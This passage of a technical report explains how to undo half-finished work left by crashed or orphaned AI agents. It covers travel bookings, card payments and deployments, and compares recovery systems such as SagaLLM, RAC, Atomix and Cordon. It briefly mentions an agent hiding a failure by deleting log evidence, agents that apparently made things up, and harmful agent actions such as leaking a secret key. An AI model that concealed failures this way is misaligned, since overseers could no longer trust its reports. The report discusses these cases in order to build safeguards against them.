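These were small, hand-picked tests, so they don't show how often such losses happen in practice. They also don't show what happens if a colleague saves a file after the recoverer checks it but before the recoverer restores it, because the other writers always finished before the recovery began.

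The coordinator should likewise compare the row in the shared travel spreadsheet with what the subagent wrote. If a colleague has since added a note about the client to the row, the coordinator should leave the row in place and mention it in its report.

### What survives the undo

Some effects remain even when every compensation works. Trofimov and Novikov's catalogue includes five anomalies relevant to this, besides its first three, which come from acting on unknown outcomes.

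| Anomaly | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompensated residue (A4) | Part of the abandoned job remains | The visa fee |
| Premature externalization (A5) | An action takes effect before anyone knows whether it will stand | A company sends a job offer, then refuses approval |
| Contaminated speculation (A6) | A committed action relies on one that the system has undone | Invitations name a meeting room that another part of the job has released |
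| Conflicting externalization (A7) | Independent changes clash, and the result depends on their order | Two coding agents publish incompatible updates to the same file |
| Phantom compensation (A8) | An outsider has already reacted | A supplier acts on an offer that the sender then withdraws |

Residue can remain because no compensating action exists, because nobody ran the action, or because it reversed only part of the effect. Once the subagent had paid the visa fee, that residue was unavoidable. Forgetting to cancel the hotel would also count as A4, but the procedure above should prevent that.

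A5 is normal in a saga, and Trofimov and Novikov count it as a violation only for systems that guarantee to hold back actions that may later be invalidated.

With A6, the company's own agents took the later action, so the recoverer can find it through the recorded dependencies and send a correction. It should send the correction even if it could recall the invitations, because people may already have read the wrong room number.

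Recovery can itself cause A7. While the coordinator removes a trip from a shared calendar, an agent working on another job may be moving meetings around it. The coordinator's claim on job 417 gives it no control over the calendar. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists this as an open problem, because rolling back one agent may require coordination with others whose actions overlap. If the calendar keeps earlier versions, someone can undo one of the conflicting changes and reapply it on top of the other. If neither change is reversible, the only general protection is to control their order in advance.

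For A8, the recoverer can do little except tell the people affected. If the sales agent has already given the client the hotel's name and the client has hired a driver, cancelling the room leaves that booking in place. The company can only ask the client to cancel the driver, and perhaps offer to pay.

### The report to the user

The recoverer then has to tell the user what it undid, what it kept, what is still unresolved and how much money is gone. For job 417, the report to the sales manager could contain:

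| | Job 417 |
|---|---|
| Undone | Hotel cancelled at 16:12, visa application withdrawn at 16:13, flight K7QX2M cancelled at 16:22 |
| Kept | The row in the travel spreadsheet, because a colleague has added a note to it |
| Unresolved | The airline has confirmed a 700-euro refund but hasn't paid it yet; the travel desk will check next week |
| Money lost | 340 euros: 60 for the hotel, 200 for the flight and 80 for the visa service |

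It should add that the agent never reserved a car or wrote to the client, so that nobody looks for a reservation or sends an unnecessary correction.

An item belongs under "undone" only if the provider has confirmed the reversal. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* separates unknown outcomes and tasks passed to a person from both completed work and successful compensation. If the airline hadn't answered, the flight would go under "unresolved", with the name of whoever is checking and the deadline of 09:00 on 9 December.

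The coordinator should work out the losses from the full log, because the final state may not show them all. If a restored subagent had booked the hotel twice and the coordinator had cancelled both rooms, no booking would remain, but the company would have paid 120 euros in fees. For the same reason, the recoverer should add its entries to the log without deleting the old ones. Chang and Geng make this a condition for accepting a repair, since an agent could otherwise make a problem seem solved by deleting the evidence. The visa timeout at 14:00 therefore stays in the log, even though the coordinator has since learned that the payment went through.

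## Bookings, payments and deployments

The fees and deadlines in Job 417 are invented. In a real job, airlines, hotels, payment companies and regulators set these terms, which differ most in what happens when nobody acts. An unpaid flight reservation eventually expires, while a cloud machine keeps running and costing money until somebody deletes it.

### Flights that lapse and flights that someone has to cancel

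When customers book a flight at least a week before departure, US rules require the airline to let them, for at least 24 hours, either hold the reservation at the quoted fare without paying or cancel it without penalty. This rule appears in *Customer Service Plan* on eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, in the text current to 9 July 2026. *DOT Signals Deregulatory Shift for Aviation Consumer Protection* (2026), the law firm Cozen O'Connor's review of that month's changes to airline rules, doesn't include the 24-hour rule among the changes and plans it lists. The firm thinks a wider review may follow, so developers should check the text again before relying on it.

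The airline chooses which of the two options to offer and doesn't have to offer both, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Buying a Ticket*. The rule doesn't cover tickets from travel agents or online travel agencies, and it doesn't entitle anyone to free date changes or name corrections. It also applies to foreign airlines, according to the department's *Guidance on the 24-hour reservation requirement* (2013).

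If a subagent is orphaned after placing a free hold, the hold lapses by itself. If the airline offers free cancellation instead, the company has already paid for the ticket, and somebody has to cancel it within the 24 hours. If the subagent pays for a ticket from an airline that offers only holds, the rule doesn't entitle the company to cancel for free.

Duffel, a company whose interface lets programs book flights, supports both kinds of booking. With a hold, the airline releases the seat if nobody pays by a stated time, and the price may change sooner. In an example from Duffel's *Holding Orders and Paying Later*, the seat is held until 20 June but the price is guaranteed only until 1 June. Some holds have no price guarantee. Duffel doesn't report schedule changes for unpaid orders, and if the airline has changed the flight's schedule, payment fails with an error. Before completing a booking,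 a recoverer should therefore check the new price against the approved budget and the new arrival time against the purpose of the trip.

Duffel's *Orders* describes a void window for paid tickets, typically the first 24 hours after payment, in which a cancelled order gets a full refund. Not every order has one, and bookings made within about a week of departure may not qualify. If the flight in job 417 had had a void window, the company would have kept the 200 euros, because the coordinator cancelled two and a half hours after the booking.

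The same interface can help a recoverer find a booking whose confirmation never reached the log. The booking software can attach labels to an order, such as the job number, and a recoverer can later search by passenger name and look for that label. Each order shows when Duffel last compared it with the airline's records, which Duffel treats as the authority, so an order last checked yesterday is weak evidence that the booking still stands. Duffel warns that a payment for a held flight may have gone through at the airline even if it ended in a server error, so the recoverer can't assume that the hold will lapse.

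Duffel's *Cancelling an Order* describes cancellation as two requests. The first returns a quote with the refund amount, its destination and an expiry time, and the second confirms it. The quote is useful because some airlines refund in credit for future flights instead of money. If a coordinator has permission to lose up to 260 euros and the quote is for 700 euros in airline credit, it should ask before confirming, since whoever gave permission probably assumed a cash refund. Only the newest quote is valid, so if the travel desk requests one while the coordinator is deciding, the coordinator's confirmation will fail and it will have to check the refund terms again.

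### Missing one flight can cancel the next

A refundable ticket can become worthless if nobody cancels it. Delta's *No Show Policy* (2025) requires customers to change or cancel before departure, and since 8 October 2025 it has applied to both refundable and non-refundable tickets. A recoverer who sees "refundable" in the record and puts off cancelling until after departure may lose the refund.

Flights on one ticket also depend on each other. Air Canada's *No Show Policy* cancels all the remaining flights on most fares when a passenger misses one without giving notice. The British consumer organization Which? says similar terms are very common among long-haul airlines, which argue that a return ticket can cost less than a single.

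A replacement orchestrator that is trying to finish a job can accidentally lose a booking the traveller still needs. Suppose the traveller has a return ticket, but the outbound flight no longer suits the meeting. The orchestrator books a train instead and leaves the outbound seat unused, because cancelling the whole ticket would lose the flight home. The airline then cancels the flight home because the traveller missed the outbound flight. The orchestrator should have asked the airline before departure what it would cost to keep only the return flight. The dependency graph should show that the flight home depends on the outbound flight, even though the agent bought both in a single step.

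### Hotels and hire cars

Booking.com's *Cancellation policies*, written for companies that sell its rooms through their own software, sorts hotel rates into three kinds:

| Rate | Cost of cancelling | Typical terms |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible | Nothing until a deadline, then a fee | The deadline may be noon on the day of arrival, or seven days before |
| Partially refundable | Always a fee | The first night, or half the price |
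| Non-refundable | The full cancellation fee from the moment of booking | Often a discounted rate |

The search results for a partially refundable room don't include the cancellation fees. These appear only in the preview before the booking is final, so the logging software should fetch the preview and save the fee schedule, including its time zone, before it sends the booking. In one of Booking.com's examples, cancellation is free until 23:00 Coordinated Universal Time on 8 December 2026. That is midnight in Paris but 18:00 in New York, so an employee in New York who took 23:00 for local time could cancel up to five hours late.

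The company may still owe money for a booking that hasn't been charged to its card. Under some of the arrangements in Booking.com's *Payment timings*, the company pays at the hotel, or online shortly before free cancellation ends. So the card statement may not show a booking that will cost 600 euros next week.

Under the default policy in Booking.com's *Cancel reservations and insurance policies v3.2*, a customer who cancels a hire car at least 48 hours before collection gets a full refund. A customer who cancels later loses the price of three days, so a rental of three days or less brings no refund. Cancelling the car also cancels any attached insurance, but cancelling the insurance leaves the car booked. A recoverer who confuses the two cancellations may report the car as cancelled while the company still has to pay for it.

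When Booking.com confirms a hotel cancellation, the room is already cancelled. For a car, however, the first reply means only that the company has accepted the request. The result can take up to an hour to appear, so the coordinator should log the car booking as "cancelling" and check again.

Repeating a hotel cancellation after a timeout is safe, but the result can be ambiguous. Booking.com's *Troubleshoot cancellation failures* recommends trying again after a short delay. The second attempt returns the error `order_not_cancellable` if the first one worked, but a reservation past its deadline returns the same error. Treating the error as success may leave a room booked, while treating it as failure may alert an employee unnecessarily, so the recoverer has to retrieve the reservation and check its status.

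If a fee applies, the program can use the cancellation request to ask the hotel to waive it. The hotel may refuse, but asking takes little extra effort if there is time left before the deadline.

### What each payment operation does to the money

A card payment has two parts that customers rarely see separately. Authorisation reserves the money, and capture takes it. Three more operations can follow.

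| Operation | Effect on the customer's money | When it is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The bank sets the amount aside, so the customer can't spend it | At the start of the order |
| Capture | The seller receives the money | Before the authorisation expires |
| Void | The bank releases the reserved amount | Before capture |
| Refund | The seller sends some or all of the money back | After capture |
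| Dispute | The customer asks the bank to reverse the charge, and the bank decides | After capture, within the bank's time limit |

Suppose a shop's orchestrator has a subagent handle a 100-euro order. The subagent has to take payment, check the stock and arrange delivery. The payment processor charges an assumed fee of 1.5% plus 25 cents for a successful payment, which comes to 1.75 euros. The orchestrator crashes after the payment step, and the shop decides to abandon the order.

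| | Capture first | Authorise first, capture last |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's position at the crash | 100 euros gone | 100 euros reserved |
| How to undo it | Refund | Void |
| Shop's loss | 1.75 euros | Nothing |
| If nobody acts | The customer has paid for goods that never arrive | The reservation expires |

The shop loses money on the refund because the payment processor Stripe keeps its processing fee, according to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*. Cancelling before capture is free. Stripe also keeps currency conversion fees, according to its *Understanding fees for refunded payments*. If the customer had paid in dollars and conversion cost 2%, the shop would lose 3.75 euros. However, Stripe handles some refunds issued very soon after the charge as reversals. It withholds no fees for these, and the charge disappears from the customer's statement.

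The last row of the table matters more than the fee, which is small. If the shop captures the payment first, it depends on a recoverer to return the customer's 100 euros, but if it only authorises the payment first, the bank releases the money when the authorisation expires, much as a provider releases an unconfirmed hold.

However, if the orchestrator crashes after the goods go out but before the capture, the shop won't be paid for the 100 euros' worth of goods unless somebody captures the payment in time. The log should therefore include the capture as a remaining step with its own deadline.

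If only part of the order shipped, the recoverer can capture part of the money. For example, if the warehouse sent a 60-euro item from a 100-euro order and the other item is out of stock, capturing 60 euros automatically releases the other 40. Stripe allows only one capture for most payments, so the recoverer should first make sure that nothing else is about to ship.

### How long an authorisation lasts

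Stripe's *Place a hold on a payment method* lists a seven-day hold for online card payments that the customer starts. For payments that the seller starts, such as a later charge to a saved card, Visa allows only four days and 18 hours. Stripe and the card companies classify each payment by signs that the cardholder took part, so an agent that pays with a saved card may get the shorter period. The software should therefore read the expiry time that Stripe attaches to each charge instead of assuming a week. Hotels, car-hire firms and some other travel businesses can ask for up to 30 days, according to Stripe.

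Some payment methods work differently. With Afterpay, which splits a price into instalments, the customer pays the first instalment at authorisation and gets it back if the seller never captures the payment. iDEAL, a Dutch bank-payment method, doesn't support separate capture, so the seller can undo a payment only by refunding it.

By default, Stripe releases the money when an authorisation expires. It is also testing an option, in private preview, that captures the payment about six hours before expiry. That option protects a shop that has shipped the goods and forgotten to capture, but it also charges the customer for an order that an orphaned subagent abandoned. Square's *Delayed Capture of a Card Payment* also describes an automatic action that depends on a setting. By default, it happens after seven days for online payments and 36 hours for in-person ones. A developer has to decide whether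 failing to charge for shipped goods is worse than charging for an abandoned order. If most interrupted orders haven't shipped, letting the authorisation lapse is the better default.

Since a March 2025 version of its API, Stripe has marked lapsed payment authorisations as "expired", according to Stripe's *Changes to balance transaction behavior for partial capture and payment cancellation flows*. Anyone who recovers the work late can therefore tell whether an authorisation lapsed or a colleague cancelled it on purpose.

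### Keys expire before the money is released

According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, version 1 of the API may delete an idempotency key once it is at least 24 hours old, after which a repeated request is treated as new. The authorisation can last seven days, so a coordinator that repeats Monday's request on Wednesday may leave the customer with 200 euros reserved for a 100-euro order. After 24 hours, the coordinator should look up the payment instead of repeating the request.

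Even within 24 hours, repeating the request may not settle the outcome. Version 1 stores the first response, even if it is a server error, and returns it every time. Version 2 tries to complete work that failed partway, without repeating work that succeeded. Version 1 also rejects a repeat whose details differ from the original, which is a useful safeguard when a language model has reworded the request.

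### Refunds that fail and refunds that happen twice

A customer usually sees a refund five to ten business days after the seller requests it. If the customer's account has closed, the refund can fail, and the money may take up to 30 days to return to the seller, who then has to find another way to pay the customer. If the seller's balance is too low, a card refund stays pending. Someone should therefore check again a month after the request that the refund went through.

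A customer who has waited a week for goods may dispute the payment with the bank just as the recoverer finds the abandoned order and refunds it. Stripe warns that both repayments can go through with bank debits, in which case the shop would pay back 200 euros for a 100-euro order. The recoverer should check for an open dispute before it sends a refund. If there is one, it should usually respond to the dispute instead of sending the refund.

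When the company is the customer, as in job 417, disputing the hotel's 60-euro fee isn't a compensating action. The hotel charged what its terms allow, and a dispute wouldn't cancel the room.

### What agent purchase protocols define

Payment companies and retailers have begun to publish protocols for purchases by AI agents. These protocols define cancellation before payment fairly well, but refunds much less well.

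OpenAI and Stripe released the first version of their Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. An agent opens a checkout session with a merchant, updates it, and then completes or cancels it. The merchant refuses a cancellation once the session is complete. After that, the merchant can report refunds to the agent's side in its order updates, but this version has no message for an agent to request one. The payment permission for the checkout has a maximum amount and an expiry time, so a merchant can't use it indefinitely if the agent disappears.

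Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from the same month, uses signed records of what the user has approved. In its first version, the user can require that goods be refundable and set when the approval expires, and an item in the cart can have a refund period in days. These details are useful in a recoverer's log because they show whether the sale allowed a refund, but the recoverer still has to get the money back from the merchant. The Universal Commerce Protocol, which Google and several retailers introduced in January 2026, also has a request to cancel a checkout and lets merchants record refunds and returns against an order.

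A recoverer can therefore use these protocols to abandon an unpaid purchase. For a paid one, the developers need to record the merchant's own refund procedure beforehand.

They should also check that an agent's order goes through the same payment steps as a person's. The *Authorize and Capture Guide* for WooCommerce, a widely used online-shop program, warns that in some configurations the shop captures payment for agents' orders immediately, even when its owner has chosen to capture later. An owner who expected an abandoned order to lapse would then have to refund it.

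### A deployment that stops at 10%

In a deployment, the company usually controls the systems involved, so more of the work can be undone. Suppose an orchestrator tells a subagent to release a new version of a customer website. The subagent creates three cloud machines, changes the database schema (the definition of its tables and columns), installs the new code on the machines and sends them 10% of the visitors. The plan was to watch for errors and then move the remaining visitors, but the orchestrator crashes first.

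The recoverer should first pause any automatic rollout, which might otherwise go from 10% to 50% while the recoverer is reading the log. If nobody recorded what would count as a successful trial, the recoverer should go back to the old version in this order.

| Step to undo | Safe recovery | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of traffic | Send all visitors to the old version | The old version is healthy and works with the present schema |
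| New code | Let requests in progress finish, then withdraw it | No scheduled job still uses it |
| Schema change | Leave it in place if the old code works with it | Whether the new code has saved data that the old code can't read |
| Cloud machines | Stop them, and delete them a few days later | They hold no logs or files that exist nowhere else |

This undoes the subagent's work in reverse order, but leaves the schema change in place. An unused column does almost no harm, while removing it would delete any data the new version had saved there.

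### Why reverting code can break a service

The first check in the table is needed because old code may not work with a new schema. Suppose the subagent renamed the column `phone` to `contact_number`. The old code still reads `phone`, so every page that displays a phone number fails. In a full release, nobody would notice until someone reverted the code to fix an unrelated bug and made the service worse. In a 10% release, the other 90% of visitors are still using the old code and get errors as soon as the subagent renames the column.

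A recoverer can't simply undo these steps one at a time, because while both versions are running, one of them will fail whichever name the column has. It has to either restore the old name and move the 10% back to the old version at nearly the same moment, or move everybody to code that nobody has finished testing. If the subagent deleted a column instead of renaming it, the data may exist only in a backup. Restoring the whole backup would erase everything customers have changed since, just as restoring the old seat count in the 1987 paper's airline example would erase later bookings.

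Developers avoid this by adding the new form before they remove the old one, a method they call expand and contract.

| Stage | Change | Returning to the previous code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add an empty, optional column `contact_number` | Safe |
| 2 | Release code that reads `phone` but writes to both columns | Safe |
| 3 | Once no older code is running, copy the existing numbers across | Safe |
| 4 | Release code that reads `contact_number` and still writes to both | Safe |
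| 5 | Release code that no longer writes to `phone` | Safe only after copying newer numbers back |
| 6 | Remove `phone` | Requires recreating and refilling the column |

The new column has to be optional because the old code doesn't use it and will add customers without filling it in. The new code also has to write to both columns. Suppose 1,000 customers an hour change their phone numbers, and the new code handles 10% of traffic but saves numbers only in `contact_number`. After two hours, 200 customers will have new numbers that the old code can't read. Reverting would bring back their old numbers without an error message, so a courier would call the wrong person.

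Copying the existing numbers also has to wait until stage 3, because any old code still running can change `phone` after the copy and leave `contact_number` out of date.

With this method, if an orchestrator crashes at 10% in stage 2, both versions of the service still work, and the recoverer has time to decide whether to finish or roll back. Stage 6 is close to a pivot. An agent shouldn't run it in the same job as the release, and a coordinator shouldn't run it just because it is the next step in the log. A person can approve it a few weeks later, when nobody expects to need the old code again.

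### Machines that nobody is using

The three machines cause no errors, so nobody may notice them. At an assumed price of 0.10 euros an hour, one machine left running for a 30-day month costs

0.10 × 24 × 30 = 72 euros

and all three cost 216. A machine with several AI chips at 30 euros an hour would cost 21,600 euros.

The company can limit the loss by giving each machine an expiry tag, such as "job 52, delete after 18:00 tomorrow". The tag does nothing by itself, so the company also needs a cleaning program that regularly finds and deletes expired machines. With a 24-hour tag and an hourly check, an abandoned machine costs at most about 2.50 euros. The cleaning program should run outside the orchestrator's account, for the same reason as the coordinator.

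The software should include the tag in the request that creates the machine. If it adds the tag afterward, a crash between the two steps will leave the machine untagged, and the cleanup program will skip it. Companies can enforce this by rejecting any request to create a machine without a tag.

If the deployment succeeds but the orchestrator crashes before removing the tags, the cleaning program will shut down the machines that now run the website. The program should therefore check a machine for traffic before stopping it, then wait some days before deleting it, because somebody can restart a stopped machine in minutes. Disks often cost money even after the machine is stopped or deleted, so they need their own tags.

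### The three kinds of action compared

| Action | Undo | Deadline | Residue | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid flight hold | Let it lapse | The payment deadline | None, though the fare may have risen | The airline releases the seat |
| Paid flight | Void or cancel | Often 24 hours for a full refund, then the fare's terms | A penalty, or credit instead of cash | The ticket may lose its value, and later flights on it may be cancelled |
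| Flexible hotel room | Cancel | The hotel's free-cancellation deadline | None in time, a fee afterwards | The hotel charges for the room |
| Non-refundable hotel room | Ask the hotel to waive the fee | Before arrival | Usually the full price | The company pays for an empty room |
| Hire car | Cancel, then check the status | 48 hours before collection for a full refund, by Booking.com's default | Up to three days' rental | No refund after the collection time |
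| Card authorisation | Void | Usually 7 days online at Stripe | None | The money is released, unless a setting captures it |
| Captured payment | Refund, after checking for a dispute | The processor's and seller's terms | Processing and conversion fees | The customer has paid for nothing and may dispute it |
| 10% of traffic on new code | Send it back to the old version | Before an automatic rollout continues | Whatever the new version sent or saved | Some visitors stay on an unwatched version |
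| Added database column | Leave it, and remove it later if unused | None | An unused column | Almost nothing |
| Removed database column | Recreate it from another column or a backup | While the copy exists | Changes missing from the copy | Code that needs the column keeps failing |
| Cloud machine | Stop it, then delete it | Its expiry tag | The hours already used, and perhaps a disk | It costs 72 euros a month at 0.10 euros an hour |

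## Testing recovery, and how current agent systems perform

Recovery can fail because nobody has tried it, even when a company has a complete record and a recoverer with the right permissions. Researchers have published tests of four systems that automate parts of recovery: SagaLLM, Robust Agent Compensation (RAC), Atomix and Cordon. The tests suggest that a log kept by ordinary software helps an agent clean up after a failed tool call. But none of the tests permanently removed the orchestrator, so they don't show what happens to an orphaned subagent's bookings.

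### SagaLLM: a model plans the compensations

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) describes a two-phase system. First, a language model drafts itineraries until the user accepts one. The system then turns that itinerary into a saga, with a cancellation for every booking, and starts to carry it out. If a booking fails, the system cancels the earlier ones in reverse order and has the model replan the affected part.

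Models often miss errors in their own plans, so separate validation agents check each result against the user's requirements, such as a $5,000 budget. The system also stores each step's inputs, results, reasons and dependencies outside the model's context.

The travel system illustrates the design, but the tests used scheduling problems. Chang and Geng ran them between 12 and 17 March 2025 on Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and o1, all of which newer models have since overtaken. In one problem, a family is preparing a Thanksgiving dinner for 18:00 when one member's flight is delayed by three hours. Claude 3.7's new schedule left the oven unattended, allowed 30 minutes for an hour's drive and moved dinner to 18:30, all of which the prompt had explicitly ruled out.

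In another problem, friends are driving to a wedding when an accident near the airport triples travel times. DeepSeek R1's new plan had one of them, Pat, set off for the airport just after 13:00, although Pat had already arrived there at 12:40. A replacement orchestrator could make the same mistake and book a hotel room that was already booked for the job.

SagaLLM avoids this by keeping completed actions in a log that the planner can't rewrite, and replanning only what remains. For example, when Pat is ten minutes into a 30-minute drive, the remaining 20 minutes become 60 if the accident is still ahead and stay at 20 if Pat has passed it.

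These results support keeping the record outside the model. They don't show whether a model can plan cancellations that work, because the tests involved no real bookings and compensation meant removing entries from a schedule. Chang and Geng also give no success rates over repeated runs.

### Robust Agent Compensation: ordinary software does the undoing

RAC, the system that Perera and colleagues built, leaves less of the recovery to the model. An interceptor, which is software around the agent's tools, writes every call to a persistent log as pending, completed or failed. When a call fails, RAC goes through these steps:

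1. If the fault looks temporary, it waits and tries again.
2. If that doesn't work, it asks a language model for another tool that could do the same job.
3. If that fails too, it uses the log to undo everything the agent has completed.
4. It adds a summary of the failure and the recovery to the agent's context, and the agent continues from there.

RAC finds the undo tool in the developer's settings or in the tool's MCP description, and otherwise asks a language model. Perera and colleagues propose an MCP annotation, `x-compensation-tool`, that names the undo tool. This would fill one of the gaps in the standard hints, but it doesn't include a fee or a deadline.

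RAC assumes, for practical reasons, that a tool with no known undo has no side effects. If RAC reported an error whenever it found no undo, an agent couldn't even print a line of text, because printing can't be undone.

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and with a plain agent built in LangGraph, a common agent framework. They also tested the plain agent with recovery instructions and examples in its prompt. Most runs used Gemini 2.5 Flash. On planning tasks whose descriptions listed the possible failures, nearly every run succeeded, and the systems differed mainly in how many tokens (the units of text a model processes) they used. On the Thanksgiving dinner task, RAC used about 9,000 tokens and SagaLLM used 238,000.

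They then added three tasks with failures that the description didn't mention. In two, the agent schedules jobs on machines that break down, either temporarily or permanently. If a machine is permanently broken, the agent has to give up without leaving side effects. In the third, the agent books flights for three people one at a time, and the booking system always rejects the third booking, so the agent has to cancel the first two. The table gives the number of successful runs out of three.

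| Task | Model | Plain agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary breakdown | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Temporary breakdown | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Permanent breakdown | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Permanent breakdown | GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Group booking | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Group booking | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

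The group booking is the closest of these tasks to the client visit, but three runs per system are too few to rank the systems on it. If RAC and the plain agent were equally good and two of their six runs succeeded, there would be a one in five chance that both successes came from RAC.

With GPT-5.4, the most advanced model in the study, every system failed the group booking in all three runs. Perera and colleagues suspect that the model made things up. Stronger models have appeared since the study came out in May 2026, but this result is a reason not to assume that a stronger model will recover better.

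Even successful recovery can be expensive. With Gemini, RAC averaged 15 compensating calls per group booking, although only two bookings needed cancelling. It probably booked and cancelled repeatedly, because after each rollback RAC returns control to an agent that still has the original task. At 200 euros per cancelled flight, 15 cancellations would cost 3,000 euros, compared with 400 for the two that were needed.

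The comparison with SagaLLM is also weakened because it tested a repaired version. Perera and colleagues couldn't get SagaLLM's published code to work and received no reply from its authors, so they fixed it themselves, including the step that starts the second phase. They also ran SagaLLM on the permanent breakdown without its usual limits. It replanned ten times, used 5 million tokens and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up. The repairs may have contributed to this, but the result is still a good argument for limiting how often a replacement orchestrator may try again.

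The paper's tables also disagree about the Thanksgiving dinner, where one lists three successes for RAC with Gemini and another lists one.

On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, RAC succeeded in 97% to 100% of runs, depending on the industry, compared with 45% to 90% for the plain agent. Properly declining a task can count as success. Trofimov and Novikov also cite the Rubicon study's finding that the benchmark's scoring accepts a duplicated refund. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an agent left no unwanted changes behind.

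### Atomix: some actions wait until the job is settled

RAC acts after something has failed. Atomix, the system in Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, also delays some actions so that there is less to undo. It handles each action according to its type:

- Reversible actions, including bookings that someone can cancel for a fee, run immediately, and Atomix keeps a compensation ready.
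- Actions that software can hold in temporary storage, such as some file changes, take effect at the end.
- Irreversible actions, such as emails, wait at a gate. The agent receives an acknowledgement that the email is in the queue.

In the client visit, the subagent would book the hotel and flight as usual, but Atomix would hold the itinerary email. When all the steps have run, the program that controls the agents seals the group of steps so that no more can be added. Atomix then waits for earlier work on the same resources to finish, in case another agent is still changing the same booking. After that, it sends the email and treats the bookings as final. If something fails before then, Atomix discards the email and cancels the bookings in reverse order of their dependencies.

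Mohammadi and colleagues tested this on customer-service tasks for an online shop, using GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. They made tool calls fail at random, sometimes by losing the reply after the shop had made the change. A run counted as clean only if the agent completed the task and left no duplicates, residue or unfinished compensations. The table gives the share of clean runs out of 30 for each entry.

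| Method | 10% of calls fail | 30% of calls fail |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 73% | 57% |
| Checkpoint replay | 63% | 53% |
| Saga compensation | 37% | 7% |
| No protection | 27% | 0% |

At the higher fault rate, Atomix finished 57% of the 30 tasks cleanly and checkpoint replay finished 53%. The six other methods managed 0% to 7%. Real tools rarely fail that often, so these figures compare the methods under stress and don't predict everyday results. Even with no injected faults, the agent with Atomix succeeded in only 6 of 10 runs, so many of its failures probably came from the model. Mohammadi and colleagues wrote their own simplified versions of the competing methods, so the low saga score doesn't measure the performance of Temporal or any other product.

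Checkpoint replay did almost as well, even though restoring an agent doesn't restore the outside world. A second experiment, with emails, showed a larger difference between the two methods. In 500 runs where the workflow should have stopped without sending an email, Atomix sent none, checkpoint replay sent 200, saga compensation sent 400, and the unprotected agent sent all 500. In the runs that should have sent an email, every method delivered all 500.

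Two other methods that held emails back also sent no unwanted ones, so the gate probably explains this result better than the rest of Atomix's design does. The gate depends on correct labels, and when Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately gave the email tool the wrong label, 300 of the 500 unwanted emails went out. Developers who use such a gate should check the label of every tool that sends, pays or deletes.

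### Cordon: a check of the whole task before release

Cordon, from Chen and colleagues, applies file changes to a separate copy and puts requests to outside services into an outbox. It also tracks which results the agent used in which later actions. At the end of the task, it checks everything together, then releases or discards the changes.

Examining an agent's calls together can catch problems that no single call reveals. In one example, an agent investigating a fault reads a log, summarizes it and prepares a message for colleagues. Each step is routine, but the log contains a secret key, and the summary could pass it on.

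In 2026, Chen and colleagues tested Cordon with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 45 tasks that led to a harmful action. An unprotected agent carried out the action in all 45. Methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five too late. Cordon stopped all 45. But Chen and colleagues wrote the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so it may miss some harmful actions in ordinary use.

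In a separate test of recovery, scripts made five kinds of mistake in a set of files, undid them and checked whether the work could continue. Cordon passed all 15 trials. The most thorough Git clean-up passed 12, because Git didn't restore a changed file permission. The trials didn't use a language model or any outside service.

Holding every booking for the client visit in the outbox would have avoided the cancellation fees, but the subagent wouldn't have found out whether the hotel had accepted its booking until after planning the rest of the trip. Cordon therefore suits messages and file changes better than bookings that depend on one another.

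### What happens without the orchestrator

The four sets of tests introduced different failures, but in each case the system that started the job was still there or came back.

| System | What went wrong in the tests | What handled the recovery | What the recovery changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | A late flight and a traffic accident | The same planning system | Schedules |
| RAC | Failed tool calls | RAC, with the agent still running | Simulated bookings and orders |
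| Atomix | Failed calls, lost replies and, in small separate tests, crashes | The same controlling program or its restarted process | Simulated orders, test emails and database entries |
| Cordon | Harmful actions and scripted mistakes | The same Cordon installation | Held-back actions and local files |

Chang and Geng say that SagaLLM's stored history makes compensation reliable even when the original agents are unavailable. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. RAC's log might let another program take over, but Perera and colleagues didn't test that either.

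Atomix comes closer, with unit tests (small checks of one part of a program) that killed its process at four points, 50 times each. Atomix never duplicated an action, but the action was missing in all 100 trials where the crash came before it. The prototype runs in a single process, and Mohammadi and colleagues don't claim that it recovers across several machines.

It also needs the controlling program to seal each group and report when earlier work has finished. In another test, that program never reported progress, and all 200 transactions stayed blocked. If the program disappeared during the client visit, the email would probably stay in the queue, but the hotel and flight would stay booked until somebody cancelled them.

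Cordon has detailed rules for a crash. If it had prepared a task but has no record that anything ran, it aborts the task. If only some steps have receipts, it passes the task to a person. It resends a released request only if it has evidence that the first attempt didn't complete. These rules are sensible, but Chen and colleagues report no crash tests of them.

In the most relevant crash experiment, reported in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) killed the software that carries out an agent's tool calls, either before an action or after it but before its completion was recorded. The full version of the software recorded each intended action, used a stable key and, after a restart, queried the target system to find out what had happened. It duplicated nothing in 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, while each of three simpler versions produced duplicates in 117.

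Xu then turned off the post-restart query. The software still made no duplicates, but in all 100 crashes after the action, it couldn't determine whether the action had happened. A key can therefore prevent a second visa payment even when the coordinator can't determine whether the first one succeeded.

Xu had saved the models' tool requests beforehand, so no model took part in these recoveries. The results show that ordinary software can settle an interrupted action without the model that planned it. But each trial involved a single action in a test database on one computer. The software did not have to detect that an orchestrator was gone or decide whether to finish or undo a half-booked trip.

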